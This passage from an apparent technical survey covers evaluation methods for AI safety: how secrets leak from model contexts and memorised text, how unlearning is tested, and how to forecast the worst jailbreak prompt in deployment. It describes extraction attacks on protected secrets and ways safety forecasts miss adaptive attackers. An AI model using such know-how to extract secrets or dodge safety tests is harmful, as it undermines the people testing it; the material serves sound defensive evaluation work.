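A tester should report both the highest exposure and the expected number of secrets disclosed within a stated attempt budget. The highest exposure is needed because the uneven model always discloses one customer's record, which is obscured when exposure is averaged. The expected number is needed because a patient attacker gets far more secrets out of the even model, which the maximum doesn't show.

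Averaging over secrets is less misleading when the secrets are interchangeable, such as random numbers the tester made up, than when they are real records, some of which are much easier to recover than others.

### Where the model holds the secret

The design of a leak test depends on where the secret is. If it is in the context, the tester can insert a new one for every run. If the model memorised it in training, changing it requires retraining the model, so the tester either tries to extract text that was already in the training data or plants artificial records, called canaries, before training.

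Developers also try to remove information from a finished model by further training, called unlearning. Testing this takes two reference models. The original model shows how much there was to remove, and a model trained from scratch without the information shows how often a model guesses the right answer.

### Partial disclosure and chance levels

Unlike a working weapon design, a four-digit PIN can be guessed by luck, with a 1 in 10,000 chance per random guess. Every leak measure therefore needs a chance level for comparison. The table gives three measures for a random four-digit number.

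| Measure | Chance level | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Whole number correct | 0.01% | 100% |
| Average share of digits correct | 10% | 100% |
| Uncertainty left | 13.3 bits | 0 bits |

If an attacker learns only the first digit of a four-digit secret, the chance of guessing the whole number rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, an increase that a test of a few hundred secrets would probably miss. But the share of digits guessed correctly rises from 10% to 32.5%, and the attacker's uncertainty about the number falls by 3.3 bits.

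To measure the bits, the tester needs a decoder, a program that reads the model's answers and assigns a probability to each possible digit. The uncertainty left is the average of −log₂(probability assigned to the true digit), added up over the positions. Fairoze and colleagues, whose study of secrets in the context came up earlier, report both accuracy and bits. Their best results for two-digit secrets, where the chance levels are 10% and 6.64 bits, include these:

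| Model | Digits correct | Bits left |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.5% | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.5% | 3.09 |
| Grok 4 | 94.5% | 5.21 |

Grok 4 looks fairly safe when measured by bits of remaining uncertainty, even though the decoder got nearly every digit right. This can happen if the decoder is underconfident. If it gives the true digit a probability of 16% and every other digit about 9%, its top guess is always correct, but the measured uncertainty is still 5.2 bits. An attacker who knew that the top guess is right 94.5% of the time would have less than one bit of uncertainty left. The reported bits are therefore an upper limit on the true uncertainty, and a tester who publishes only the bits may make a model look safer than it is.

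### Why average privacy tests mislead

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, argue against averaging over records. They study membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a record was in a model's training data. The usual score is the share of training records that the attack identifies while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of the records that were not used.

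The argument starts with a deliberately bad defence called "name and shame". The defence outputs 1 if one fixed record was in the training data and 0 otherwise, and reveals nothing about any other record. The fixed record therefore has no privacy. But with 25,000 training records, an attack that identifies only this record scores just 0.004%, and adding more records lowers the score further.

Ordinary models show a milder form of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 undefended image classifiers, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small pictures. The attack's detection rate for training images was 4% over the whole set, 63% over the 500 most exposed images, and 99.9% for the single most exposed image. These rates correspond roughly to the mean, the tail average for the worst 1%, and the maximum.

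Training 20,000 models for every defence is impractical, so the researchers used 500 canaries that imitate the most exposed images. They trained 64 models per defence and put each canary in the training data of half of them. This gave 16,000 guesses about absent canaries, enough to measure a false alarm rate of 0.1%, or 16 errors. On undefended models, randomly mislabelled pictures were about as exposed as the worst real image. Using the 500 most exposed real images instead would have given 63%, because exposure falls quickly after the first few.

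| Defence | Random images, standard attack | Canaries, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| DFKD (trains a second model on synthetic images) | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| MoCo (learns mostly from unlabelled images) | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| HAMP (hides the model's confidence) | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss (limits how closely the model fits) | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA (combines models that did not see the image) | 6.8% | 52.7% |
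| DP-SGD (adds noise during training) | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| None | 13.4% | 100% |

DFKD looks like the best defence in the middle column but is the second worst in the last. DP-SGD is unremarkable on average but protects the canaries far better than the other defences, even though the researchers added so little noise that its formal guarantee was meaningless.

In the last column, the images are different and, for some defences, so is the attack. For MoCo, the adapted attack alone raised the score on random images from 2.0% to 23.6%, and switching to canaries then raised it to 65.0%. For DFKD, RelaxLoss and SELENA, the researchers used the standard attack throughout, so the whole increase comes from the choice of images.

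Designers of such defences often object that a full worst case, in which an adversary picks both the dataset and the target, is too pessimistic. Aerni and colleagues largely agree, but argue that this doesn't justify the other extreme. They aim for a middle position, the most exposed record in a natural dataset.

Canaries occupy that middle position only if similar real records exist. For SELENA, the effective canary was a mislabelled image with a duplicate in the training data. The attack scored only 13.8% on mislabelled images without planted duplicates. SELENA's developers had conjectured that such pairs would be rare in practice, but Aerni and colleagues searched CIFAR-10 and found several near-duplicates with different labels. When a mislabelled copy was always present, the attack identified 99.7% of the canaries, but the researchers found no natural pair of that kind and describe the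 setting as not entirely realistic. A canary result is therefore most convincing when the tester can show that a similar real record exists.

The percentages describe image classifiers and don't carry over to language models, but the dilution of averages does.

### Secrets in the context

Fairoze and colleagues gave eight commercial models a random one-, two-, four- or eight-digit number and told them to keep it private. They sent 18 prompt templates that never mentioned the secret, then measured how well a decoder could infer it from the answers. For each model and secret length, they report the combination of prompt, decoder and number of answers that leaked the most.

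The models fall into a leaky tier of six and a resistant tier of two, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. In the leaky tier, the decoder always recovered one-digit secrets. For four-digit secrets, it got 63% to 89% of the digits right, and it recovered the whole number 82% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the resistant tier, it recovered one-digit secrets 99% of the time for Grok and 37% for GPT-5.4 nano, but it removed almost none of the uncertainty about two-digit secrets, leaving 6.52 and 6.62 of 6.64 bits, respectively.

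At eight digits, the decoder recovered up to 41% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's digits and always got the first digit right. The researchers write that the resistant tier never exceeds chance at four or more digits, but they also report first-digit accuracy at eight digits of 19% for GPT-5.4 nano and above 30% for every other model, including Grok 4.1 Fast.

The chance level for a best result is higher than 10% because of the winner's curse. Each score comes from about 100 test secrets, so even if 18 templates all leaked nothing, the best of them would get about 16% of first digits right. Trying several decoders would raise this further. GPT-5.4 nano's 19% could be mostly luck, but luck can't plausibly explain 30%. Running the whole selection procedure on answers that the model wrote without seeing the secret gives a fair estimate of the chance level.

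Every two-digit value in the test also appeared among the decoder's training examples, compared with only five of 98 four-digit values. The researchers consider this overlap realistic for two-digit secrets, since an attacker can try all 100 values in advance. However, the two-digit results provide little evidence about secrets with too many possible values to list.

Leakage depended heavily on the kind of prompt. Requests for lists or grids of numbers with the same length as the secret leaked the most, while open-ended writing and two-turn conversations leaked almost nothing on any model. Ordinary traffic rarely includes requests for random numbers, so an average over it would be close to chance even for the leaky tier. The best case describes an attacker who can choose what to ask, and it can change with the set of prompts. With the fixed templates alone, whole-number recovery was 44% for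 both Opus and Gemini. The 82% for Opus came from additional prompts that depended on earlier results, and these did worse than the fixed templates on Gemini.

The wording of the confidentiality instruction also matters. On Opus, the share of digits correct was 5% with a one-line instruction and 64% with a long, emphatic policy. The researchers attribute this to suppression, meaning that the model writes the protected number less often than chance would predict, so its absence reveals it. Gemini suppressed the number almost completely under every wording. Results for two models are thus comparable only if both received the same instruction, and even then a different instruction might reverse their order.

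### Personal facts in routine answers

In a more natural test, Fairoze and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 random selections from 15 stored facts about one user, such as a health condition or a financial event, and asked it to do everyday tasks. They checked whether the answers revealed which facts were in the context. Such a disclosure is partial, because knowing that the model had a fact reveals less than reading the fact in full.

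A language-model judge that looked for explicit mentions detected 8.2% of the facts that were present and wrongly reported 2.4% of those that were absent. At the same false alarm rate, a classifier trained on the model's answers detected 14.0% of the present facts. With a looser threshold it detected 63.8%, but it also wrongly reported about 32% of absent facts. Guessing would give equal rates for present and absent facts, so the classifier finds a real signal, but an attacker couldn't rely on it in a single case. The test covers only one user, so it can't show whether some people are more exposed than others.

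When an assistant keeps the same facts for years, each fact also has many chances to leak. If the assistant does 20 tasks a day and a fact has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking in each task, the fact has a 52% chance of leaking within a year, assuming the tasks are independent.

### Memorised text

For text memorised in training, the tester splits a passage into an opening, which becomes the prompt, and a continuation z. The leak probability p_z is defined as the chance that one sampled answer reproduces z word for word. A tester with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate p_z without sampling, by multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens in z. For example, if each token in a 50-token continuation has a probability of 96.4%, p_z is about 16%.

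*PrivacyGuard*, a framework for privacy audits, converts such probabilities into a number of attempts, an approach that *PrivacyGuard* (2025) presents as more informative than a single yes-or-no test. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the formula. To extract the passage at least once with probability q, an attacker needs

n ≥ ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p_z)

independent answers. If p_z is 16.2%, for example, four answers give a better than even chance, and 17 give 95%. A relaxed version also counts answers within a stated distance of the original, which covers partial disclosure.

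A model that hasn't memorised a passage has practically no chance of reproducing it. Even if ordinary language made every token in a 50-token passage 50% predictable, p_z would be about one in 10¹⁵. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) therefore counts a passage as extracted when p_z reaches a chosen threshold well above any value a model would produce without having memorised the text. This classifies each passage separately, so the book's average doesn't hide a page that the model can recite.

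### Bounds on what unlearning leaves behind

Most tests of unlearning use greedy decoding, which produces a single answer per question. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, instead draw many answers to each question and calculate upper limits on leakage. For yes-or-no leaks they use the Clopper–Pearson limit described earlier. For partial leaks they score each answer from 0 to 1 and limit the chance that an answer scores above a threshold t:

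upper limit = share of n answers scoring above t + √(ln(1/α) / 2n),

where 1 − α is the confidence. This holds for every threshold at once, so the tester can choose t after seeing the results. It is loose for rare leaks, however. If none of 1,024 answers scores above t, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 3.8%. A tester who fixes t beforehand can treat the result as yes or no and use Clopper–Pearson, which gives 0.3%.

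Scholten and colleagues applied the yes-or-no limit to a version of Llama 2 (now an old model) that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The model appeared to have forgotten under greedy decoding, but for 38% of the questions, the upper limit on the leak probability was above 10%.

That is an upper limit, not a measured rate. With 28 answers or fewer, the limit exceeds 10% even if none of them leaks. With 1,024 answers, as the researchers drew for individual questions in another test, it exceeds 10% only if more than about 8% of them leak. The limits apply only to the exact questions asked, as the researchers acknowledge, so a reworded question could leak more.

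For use during development, they propose a simpler score, the mean leakage plus twice its standard deviation. It can distinguish two models whose partial leaks have the same mean but different spreads. For yes-or-no leaks, the mean determines the standard deviation, so the score adds no information beyond the mean. A leak probability of 1% gives a score of 0.21, so the score should not be read as a probability.

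### Leakage over repeated attempts

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, criticise this approach for averaging over answers when an attacker needs only the best one. They define

leak@k = the expected highest leakage score among k sampled answers,

and average it over questions. When every score is 0 or 1, this is the failure rate within k attempts, and the subset-counting estimate from the previous section applies. Their criticism is fair for mean scores, but less so for Scholten and colleagues' yes-or-no limits. A limit of 10% per answer implies a limit of 65% within ten answers, so the tester can easily convert one into the other.

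The researchers drew 200 answers per question on three benchmarks. The main one, TOFU, contains questions about 200 invented authors, 20 of whom the model has to forget. The table shows leak@k for a small Llama 3.2 model, where a separate language model judged whether each answer implied the correct one.

| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
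| Trained without the 20 authors | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| Unlearned with NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| Unlearned with LoUK | 4.9% | 28.8% | 60.2% |
| Unlearned with PMC | 1.0% | 7.0% | 14.9% |
| Unlearned with RULE | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

The column for one answer is the mean. Drawing more answers makes the mean more precise but doesn't raise it. If one of 200 answers to a question leaks, that question's mean rises by only half a percentage point, but its leak@128 is 64%. The ranking of methods can also change with the number of answers drawn. LoUK leaks less than half as much as BLUR-NPO when one answer is drawn, but more when 128 are.

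Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget. The second row weakens that conclusion, because a model that never saw the 20 authors still scores 62.2% at 128 answers, through lucky guesses, judge errors or both. Relative to this model, NPO leaves 31% of the original model's excess at one answer and 47% at 128. That is a real failure, but much smaller than a reader would infer from 74.5%. BLUR-NPO and LoUK score below this model at 128 answers, so the test gives no evidence that they leak anything.

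The chance level rises with k in the other benchmarks as well. In one example from MUSE-News, which uses BBC articles, a model that had never seen the article gave the correct number of a new bus route in at least one of 64 answers. The third benchmark, WMDP, includes four-option multiple-choice questions, and random guessing would get such a question right at least once in ten tries 94% of the time.

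Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. Top-p sampling draws each token from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p. On TOFU, leakage grew quickly with k when p was 1.0. It hardly grew when p was 0.2, even at temperature 1.0, because the answers were nearly identical. A low p protects the information only where users can't change the setting.

RULE, the researchers' own method, has the lowest figures. It finds leaking answers to the forget questions and trains the model against them. On TOFU, the test uses those same questions, so RULE's results could be worse on new wordings.

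Leak@k takes the worst answer to each question but still averages over questions, so it can hide an exposed secret. If every question had PMC's mean leak probability of 1.0%, 128 answers to each would produce a leak on 72% of questions. The actual figure is 14.9%, so the leaks must be concentrated on a minority of questions. Those leaks could be spread among the 20 forgotten authors, who have 20 questions each, or they could expose a few authors almost completely. Calculating leak@k separately for each author would show which is the case.

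## Forecasting the worst prompt in deployment

A developer may test a few thousand prompts before releasing a model that will receive billions. A kind of prompt that makes up one in a hundred million will almost certainly appear in that traffic but not in the test. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a tester needs about 300,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one from the worst 1 in 100,000. With fewer prompts, any figure for that part of the tail depends on an assumption about the tail's shape.

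A prompt's failure probability, p(x), is informative even when every answer in the test is harmless. A prompt that fails 5% of the time and one that fails 0.001% of the time will usually both produce a refusal, but the 5% prompt is much closer to being a reliable jailbreak. Jones and colleagues therefore track the highest failure probabilities as a test grows. They assume, and test, that if these probabilities rise steadily from 100 prompts to 1,000, they will keep rising at the same pace up to 100,000.

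### Fitting the line

The method, which they call the Gumbel-tail method, has four steps:

1. Convert each failure probability to an elicitation score, ψ = −log(−log p(x)), using natural logarithms.
2. Rank the m test prompts by score and estimate how rare each score is. The share of all prompts that score at least as high as the one at rank i is roughly i/(m + 1).
3. Fit a straight line through the ten highest scores by least squares: log(share) = aψ + b. The slope a is negative because high scores are rare.
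4. Extend the line to a share of one in n. The score there is ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to a failure probability of exp(−exp(−ψ)).

A failure probability of 0.1% gives a score of −1.93, 50% gives 0.37, and 99% gives 4.60. The score has no upper limit, so the line can rise indefinitely without the forecast probability exceeding 100%.

Suppose a tester measures p(x) for 999 prompts, and the ten highest values are these:

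| Rank | p(x) | ψ | Estimated share | log(share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | −1.10 | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| 2 | 2.3% | −1.33 | 0.002 | −6.21 |
| 3 | 1.3% | −1.47 | 0.003 | −5.81 |
| 4 | 0.9% | −1.55 | 0.004 | −5.52 |
| 5 | 0.6% | −1.63 | 0.005 | −5.30 |
| 6 | 0.4% | −1.71 | 0.006 | −5.12 |
| 7 | 0.3% | −1.76 | 0.007 | −4.96 |
| 8 | 0.25% | −1.79 | 0.008 | −4.83 |
| 9 | 0.2% | −1.83 | 0.009 | −4.71 |
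| 10 | 0.15% | −1.87 | 0.010 | −4.61 |

The fitted line is log(share) = −2.97ψ − 10.16. Extending it gives these forecasts:

| One prompt in | ψ | Forecast failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.10 | 5% |
| 10,000 | −0.32 | 25% |
| 100,000 | 0.45 | 53% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.23 | 75% |

If the other 989 prompts almost never produce a failure, a test with one answer per prompt has an 89% chance of recording no failures. Closer measurement of the same prompts suggests that a deployment of 100,000 prompts will include one that produces a failure about half the time.

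The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three shapes. In the upper tail of one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share falls almost linearly as the score rises. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores behave this way, by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a language model's prediction error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the training effort. Taking the highest-scoring of n prompts is also a kind of search, with n as the effort. This analogy doesn't prove the assumption, so the case for the line depends on how well it forecasts.

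### Three targets

The one-in-n quantile is a means of forecasting three quantities that matter to a developer.

The worst-query risk is the highest failure probability among n deployment prompts. Its forecast is the one-in-n value, which is 53% for 100,000 prompts in the example. The actual maximum varies between deployments and exceeds the true one-in-n value about 63% of the time, because the chance that all n prompts fall below that value is (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37%. A developer who wants a figure with only a 5% chance of being exceeded can read the line at about 20 times the number of prompts. In the example, this raises the forecast from 53% to 79%, assuming the line is exact.

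To estimate behaviour frequency, the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold, the tester converts the threshold to ψ and reads the share off the line. A threshold of 50% corresponds to ψ = 0.37, where the line gives a share of about one in 77,000.

Jones and colleagues estimate aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure across all n prompts, by simulating a deployment. They draw most of the failure probabilities from the test results and the rarest ones from the line. In the example, the ten prompts in the table and the part of the line beyond them give an aggregate risk of about 86% for 10,000 prompts, although the forecast for the single worst prompt is 25%.

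### How well the forecasts did

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts. The target models, all from 2024, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training. The researchers repeatedly drew a fit set of 100 to 1,000 prompts to make the forecast and a deployment set of 10,000 to 90,000 others to check it.

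For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the fit set. This is called the log-normal method because it implies that −log p has a log-normal distribution. It extrapolates from typical prompts instead of the worst ones. The table shows each method's average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Target | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
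|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, is large in relative terms, but the average absolute error in these tests of worst-query risk was below two percentage points. The absolute error was small because the tests defined "failure" as writing one specific harmful sentence, and a model is very unlikely to write exactly that sentence even when it is willing to help. The researchers chose this stand-in because they could calculate its probability in one pass, without sampling any answers.

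The Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average error, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts fitted to more prompts were more accurate. The average error ranged from 1.3 to 2.3 with 100 prompts, depending on the size of the deployment, and from 1.2 to 1.5 with 1,000.

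A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, and the log-normal method in 72%. Small underestimates of the tail turn into large ones for behaviour frequency, because the share of prompts falls exponentially as the score rises. This is why the log-normal method does so badly in the middle row. Averaging the Gumbel-tail forecasts from many fit sets roughly halved their error for behaviour frequency, which means that much of the error came from which prompts happened to be in the fit set.

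A smaller experiment came closer to an ordinary jailbreak test. The researchers sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts, and counted an answer as a failure if it contained a keyword essential to the harmful instructions. They used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the failure rate of the worst prompt among up to 10,000. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the deployment would be no worse than the test gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude, or a factor of three. When no prompt used to make the forecast failed more than half the time but some deployment prompt did, the forecast correctly predicted this in 75% of cases.

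That is encouraging evidence for the method on the quantity that matters most, but it covers only one model and deployments of modest size. None of the tests went beyond about three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of prompts, but checking this would require collecting billions of failure probabilities.

An imprecise forecast can also help. The researchers considered a team with a fixed budget that must choose between two prompt-writing models to find the worst prompt. One model could write 10 to 100 times as many prompts as the other on that budget. Choosing by forecast gave the better option in 63% of 223 comparisons, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100, choosing by forecast was right 79% of the time.

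### Obtaining the scores

Fitting the line requires a nonzero failure estimate for each of the ten prompts with the highest failure probabilities, which ordinary sampling may not provide. A prompt with no failures in 100 answers has an estimated p(x) of zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. In the worked example, a test with 100 answers per prompt would probably record no failures for most of the top ten. Jones and colleagues increased the number of answers to 500 for substances where fewer than ten prompts had produced any failures. They also suggest dropping prompts early if their first answers show they are unlikely to reach the top ten.

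Small errors in p(x) matter less. At p(x) = 0.15%, a 30% overestimate raises the score by only about 0.04, while the ten scores in the example span 0.78.

False alarms by the judge are more serious, and they can lower the forecast even though they raise every measured failure probability. Suppose the judge in the example catches every failure but also wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. The forecast for one prompt in 100,000 then falls from 53% to 32%. The tenth-highest failure probability rises almost eightfold, from 0.15% to 1.15%, while the highest rises only from 5% to 6%. This brings the ten scores closer together, so extrapolating the line through them gives a slower rise in failure probability.

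Angell and colleagues propose their importance-sampling estimates as a better input than the probability of a fixed sentence, because those estimates cover every answer that the judge would call harmful. They also made a forecast of their own, without fitting a line. Let F(τ) be the share of test prompts whose failure probability is at most τ. If the deployment prompts come independently from the same distribution, then

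chance that the worst of n prompts exceeds τ = 1 − F(τ)^n.

If 1% of the test prompts fail more than half the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new prompts will fail that often.

Angell and colleagues tried this on the Grok-3 rewordings described earlier, 7,725 prompts from 309 requests. They used a random 30% as the fit set and the other 70% as the deployment set. They describe the resulting predictions as reliable at different thresholds, which they support with a plot, and they don't report an average error.

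The test was much easier than those of Jones and colleagues. The deployment set was only 2.3 times the size of the fit set, and because the split was random, almost every request had rewordings in both sets. The forecast therefore covered new wordings of familiar requests, not new requests. The formula is also limited by the fit set. When τ is above the highest failure probability in that set, F(τ) equals 1 and the forecast risk is zero however large n becomes. The formula can forecast for a larger sample within the part of the tail that the test reached, but forecasting further requires an assumption like the straight line.

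### Why the line misses

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, work out where the errors of the Gumbel-tail forecast come from. They compare the forecast score with the highest score in the deployment set:

forecast − actual = T + C − G + a small remainder.

T is ranking noise, C is the effect of curvature in the tail, and G is the effect of a rare kind of prompt missing from the fit set. A positive total means the forecast was too high.

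| Term | Cause | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| T | A prompt's rank only roughly indicates how rare its score is | Random, but too high on average with ten scores |
| C | The tail is not straight | Too high if scores rise more and more slowly, too low if they rise faster and faster |
| G | The deployment contains a rare, dangerous kind of prompt that the fit set missed | Too low |

Estimating rarity from rank would add error even if the tail were perfectly straight. The highest of 999 scores is assigned a rarity of one in 1,000, but its true rarity varies from sample to sample. On the logarithmic scale used for the fit, it is on average closer to one in 1,800. The method therefore tends to treat the top score as more common than it is, which makes the line too steep. Fitting rarity as a function of score and then solving for the score, instead of fitting the score directly, makes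 the line steeper still.

The resulting bias grows as the forecast reaches further. For a deployment 100 times the size of the fit set, the average forecast equals the expected worst score of a deployment 4.6 times larger than the real one. This fits two findings by Jones and colleagues. Their method underestimated the risk in well under half of cases, and in the comparison of prompt-writing models, it tended to overestimate more for longer-range forecasts.

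Schwarzer and Niekum derive a correction that removes the average bias exactly when the tail is straight. In the worked example, this means reading the line at 31,000 prompts instead of 100,000, which lowers the forecast from 53% to 39%. They argue against keeping the higher figure as a safety margin, because the size of the bias depends on the number of scores, the size of the deployment and the shape of the tail. A margin that the developer chooses openly and adds to an accurate forecast is easier to defend.

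The random part of T is larger than the bias, and no correction removes it. With ten scores from 44 prompts and a forecast for 891 prompts, the typical error is equivalent to misjudging the deployment size by a factor of 25. The best possible method using the same ten scores could reduce this factor only to about ten. Using more scores reduces the noise, but the line then has to fit a wider stretch of the tail, where curvature may matter more.

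Curvature depends on the model being tested. If scores rise more and more slowly as prompts get rarer, the straight-line forecast is too high. This happens when scores approach an upper bound, for example because even the most effective prompts cause a failure only 60% of the time. If scores rise faster and faster, the forecast is too low.

The G term arises when a rare kind of prompt makes up a share ε of the traffic. The chance that m fit prompts include none of that kind while N deployment prompts include at least one is

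(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N].

In the invented population, family E makes up 0.4% of prompts. In 67% of cases, a fit set of 100 prompts misses family E and a deployment of 10,000 contains it. All the fit prompts then have p(x) = 0.1%, and the data contain no sign that the worst deployment prompt fails 60% of the time. No statistical method can make an accurate forecast from the common prompts alone when their scores carry no information about the rare ones.

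A larger fit set can produce the opposite error in the same population. Among 999 prompts, about four will come from family E. The line then runs from a cluster of scores at p(x) = 0.1% to a cluster at 60%, and its forecast for one prompt in 100,000 is almost 100%. The true value is still 60%, because nothing in the population is worse than family E. The top ten scores usually all come from family E only when the fit set contains well over ten family E prompts on average, which here requires several thousand prompts. The invented population is an extreme case because it has only two failure probabilities, but a real test that mixes weak prompts with a few strong attacks could look similar.

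### Forecasts for real users' prompts

In their main tests, Jones and colleagues generated all the prompts for a substance by giving one model a single instruction, so the prompts may have been more alike than those of real users. Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the forecast on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, using prompts the dataset marks as toxic. They defined failure as an answer that begins with an offensive word, which is milder than harmful help or a leak but has a probability that can be calculated exactly. The forecast under-predicted the worst case for all eleven open models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

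Ranking noise usually pushes the forecast up, so the shape of these tails must have more than offset it. Either the scores rose faster than a straight line, or the deployment sets contained rare kinds of prompt that the fit sets lacked. In one example with the smallest Qwen3 model, a forecast from a fit set of 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for 2,050 others, even though the deployment set was only about eight times the size of the fit set. Schwarzer and Niekum picked that example to illustrate a large error, so a typical error would be smaller.

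The two papers' results don't conflict, since they cover different prompts, failures and models. But they suggest that accurate forecasts on prompts from a single source are weak evidence of accuracy on varied traffic. A developer can check this before release by holding back most of the available prompts, forecasting their worst case from a small fit set, and repeating with different random splits. If the forecasts are consistently too low for a held-out set ten times the size of the fit set, there is no reason to trust them for traffic 100,000 times its size.

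Schwarzer and Niekum's own remedy is to fine-tune the model, instead of changing the forecast, so that the worst scores in a deployment set lie closer to the line from a fit set. On WildChat, a version of this training designed to alter the model as little as possible cut the total squared error by more than two-thirds and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out prompt sets. The approach is promising for a developer who needs many forecasts for the same model, but the training requires failure probabilities for large deployment sets. An accurate forecast is also not in itself a sign of safety, because a model that almost always fails is easy to forecast.

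### What the forecast assumes about future prompts

All of these forecasts assume that the prompts used for fitting and the prompts seen in deployment are independent draws from one distribution. A test based on a small public trial can roughly meet this assumption at first, but users change what they ask as they learn what a model can do. Jones and colleagues note that data from such a trial can't capture changes over time.

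The worst prompt is especially sensitive to such changes. If the two distributions differ, the forecast error also includes the gap between their tails at the depth of the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that this gap can be arbitrarily large in a big enough deployment, even when the distributions are almost identical by standard measures of distance. Suppose a new jailbreak always works and makes up one in a million prompts. The mean failure rate rises by only 0.0001 percentage points, and almost any comparison of the old and new traffic would find no difference. But a deployment of a billion prompts would contain about a thousand copies of the jailbreak, so the worst-query risk would be 100%.

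The forecast assumes an attacker who draws prompts at random and ignores the answers, and Jones and colleagues say that they studied only attackers of this kind. A real, adaptive attacker keeps the wording that came closest to working, changes it and tries again. After 1,000 attempts, such an attacker may have reached a part of the tail that random drawing would reach only after millions. Reading the forecast line at n = 1,000 would then badly underestimate the risk. The attacker may also use a kind of prompt from outside the distribution, which no number of random draws would produce.

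Sharing a successful prompt undermines the forecast, just as it changes the mean failure rate. The worked example's figure of one prompt in 77,000 is reassuring only as long as people have to find such prompts by chance.

The alternative to forecasting is to search for bad prompts directly, as an attacker would. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can mislead, either by finding prompts so strange that no user would send them or by missing a common weakness because it explored the wrong kind of prompt or got stuck. Forecasts and searches fail for different reasons, so it makes sense to use forecasts for ordinary traffic and searches for determined attackers, and to report the results separately.

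Jones and colleagues suggest that operators also keep forecasting after release, by tracking the highest failure probability in live traffic and refitting the line as new prompts arrive. The operator then has less far to extrapolate and can see when new scores depart from the line. A sudden run of scores far above it would be a sign that users have found a kind of prompt the test did not contain.

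## Designing held-out prompt splits

A filter or a round of safety training can do well in a test only because its developer had already worked with very similar prompts. A held-out split guards against this by keeping some prompts, families of prompts or secrets out of training and tuning. The tester's choice of what to hold out determines which new situations the result covers.

### What can be held out

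| Kept out of training and tuning | What the test then covers |
|---|---|
| Wordings | New ways of phrasing requests the developer already has |
| Source requests | New harmful requests, sent with familiar tricks |
| Secrets | Passwords or records the defence has never had to protect |
| Families | Kinds of approach the developer has never seen |
| Attackers | Prompts from people or programs that supplied none of the training data |

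A tester can hold out one of these at a time or several at once. Sending both old and new requests through both old and new families gives four combinations to measure. If the failure rate rises only in the two combinations with new families, the developer should collect more families, because more requests would not help much.

A large set of prompts may contain less variety than its size suggests. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, used a released collection of twelve attack families, one of which repeated the same request in every prompt and varied mainly the machine-optimised suffix. Any split of that family would test new suffixes but never a new request. The study therefore describes a replacement set of 850 prompts, each combining a different request with the same attack template. It also tested the 850 requests without suffixes, which helps to show whether a detector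 reacts to the request or to the attack. The suffixes were not optimised again for the new requests, so some of these prompts may be weaker attacks than the originals.

Test secrets also need to be held out from training, because a model trained to protect 33 particular passwords may have learned only to avoid those 33 words. Holding out values may be impossible for very short secrets, as in the experiments by Fairoze and colleagues, where every two-digit value in the test also appeared in the decoder's training data.

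A held-out set of prompts from a new attacker is still fixed and written without knowledge of the defence. No fixed set can imitate adaptive testing, in which an attacker sees the defence's answers and keeps changing the prompts to beat it.

### Rewordings on both sides of a random split

Suppose a tester has v versions of each request and assigns a share f of all prompts to the training set at random. A given request ends up entirely in training with probability f^v and entirely in the test with probability (1 − f)^v. Otherwise it has versions on both sides:

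chance that a request is on both sides = 1 − f^v − (1 − f)^v.

| Versions of each request | 80% training, 20% test | 30% training, 70% test |
|---|---|---|
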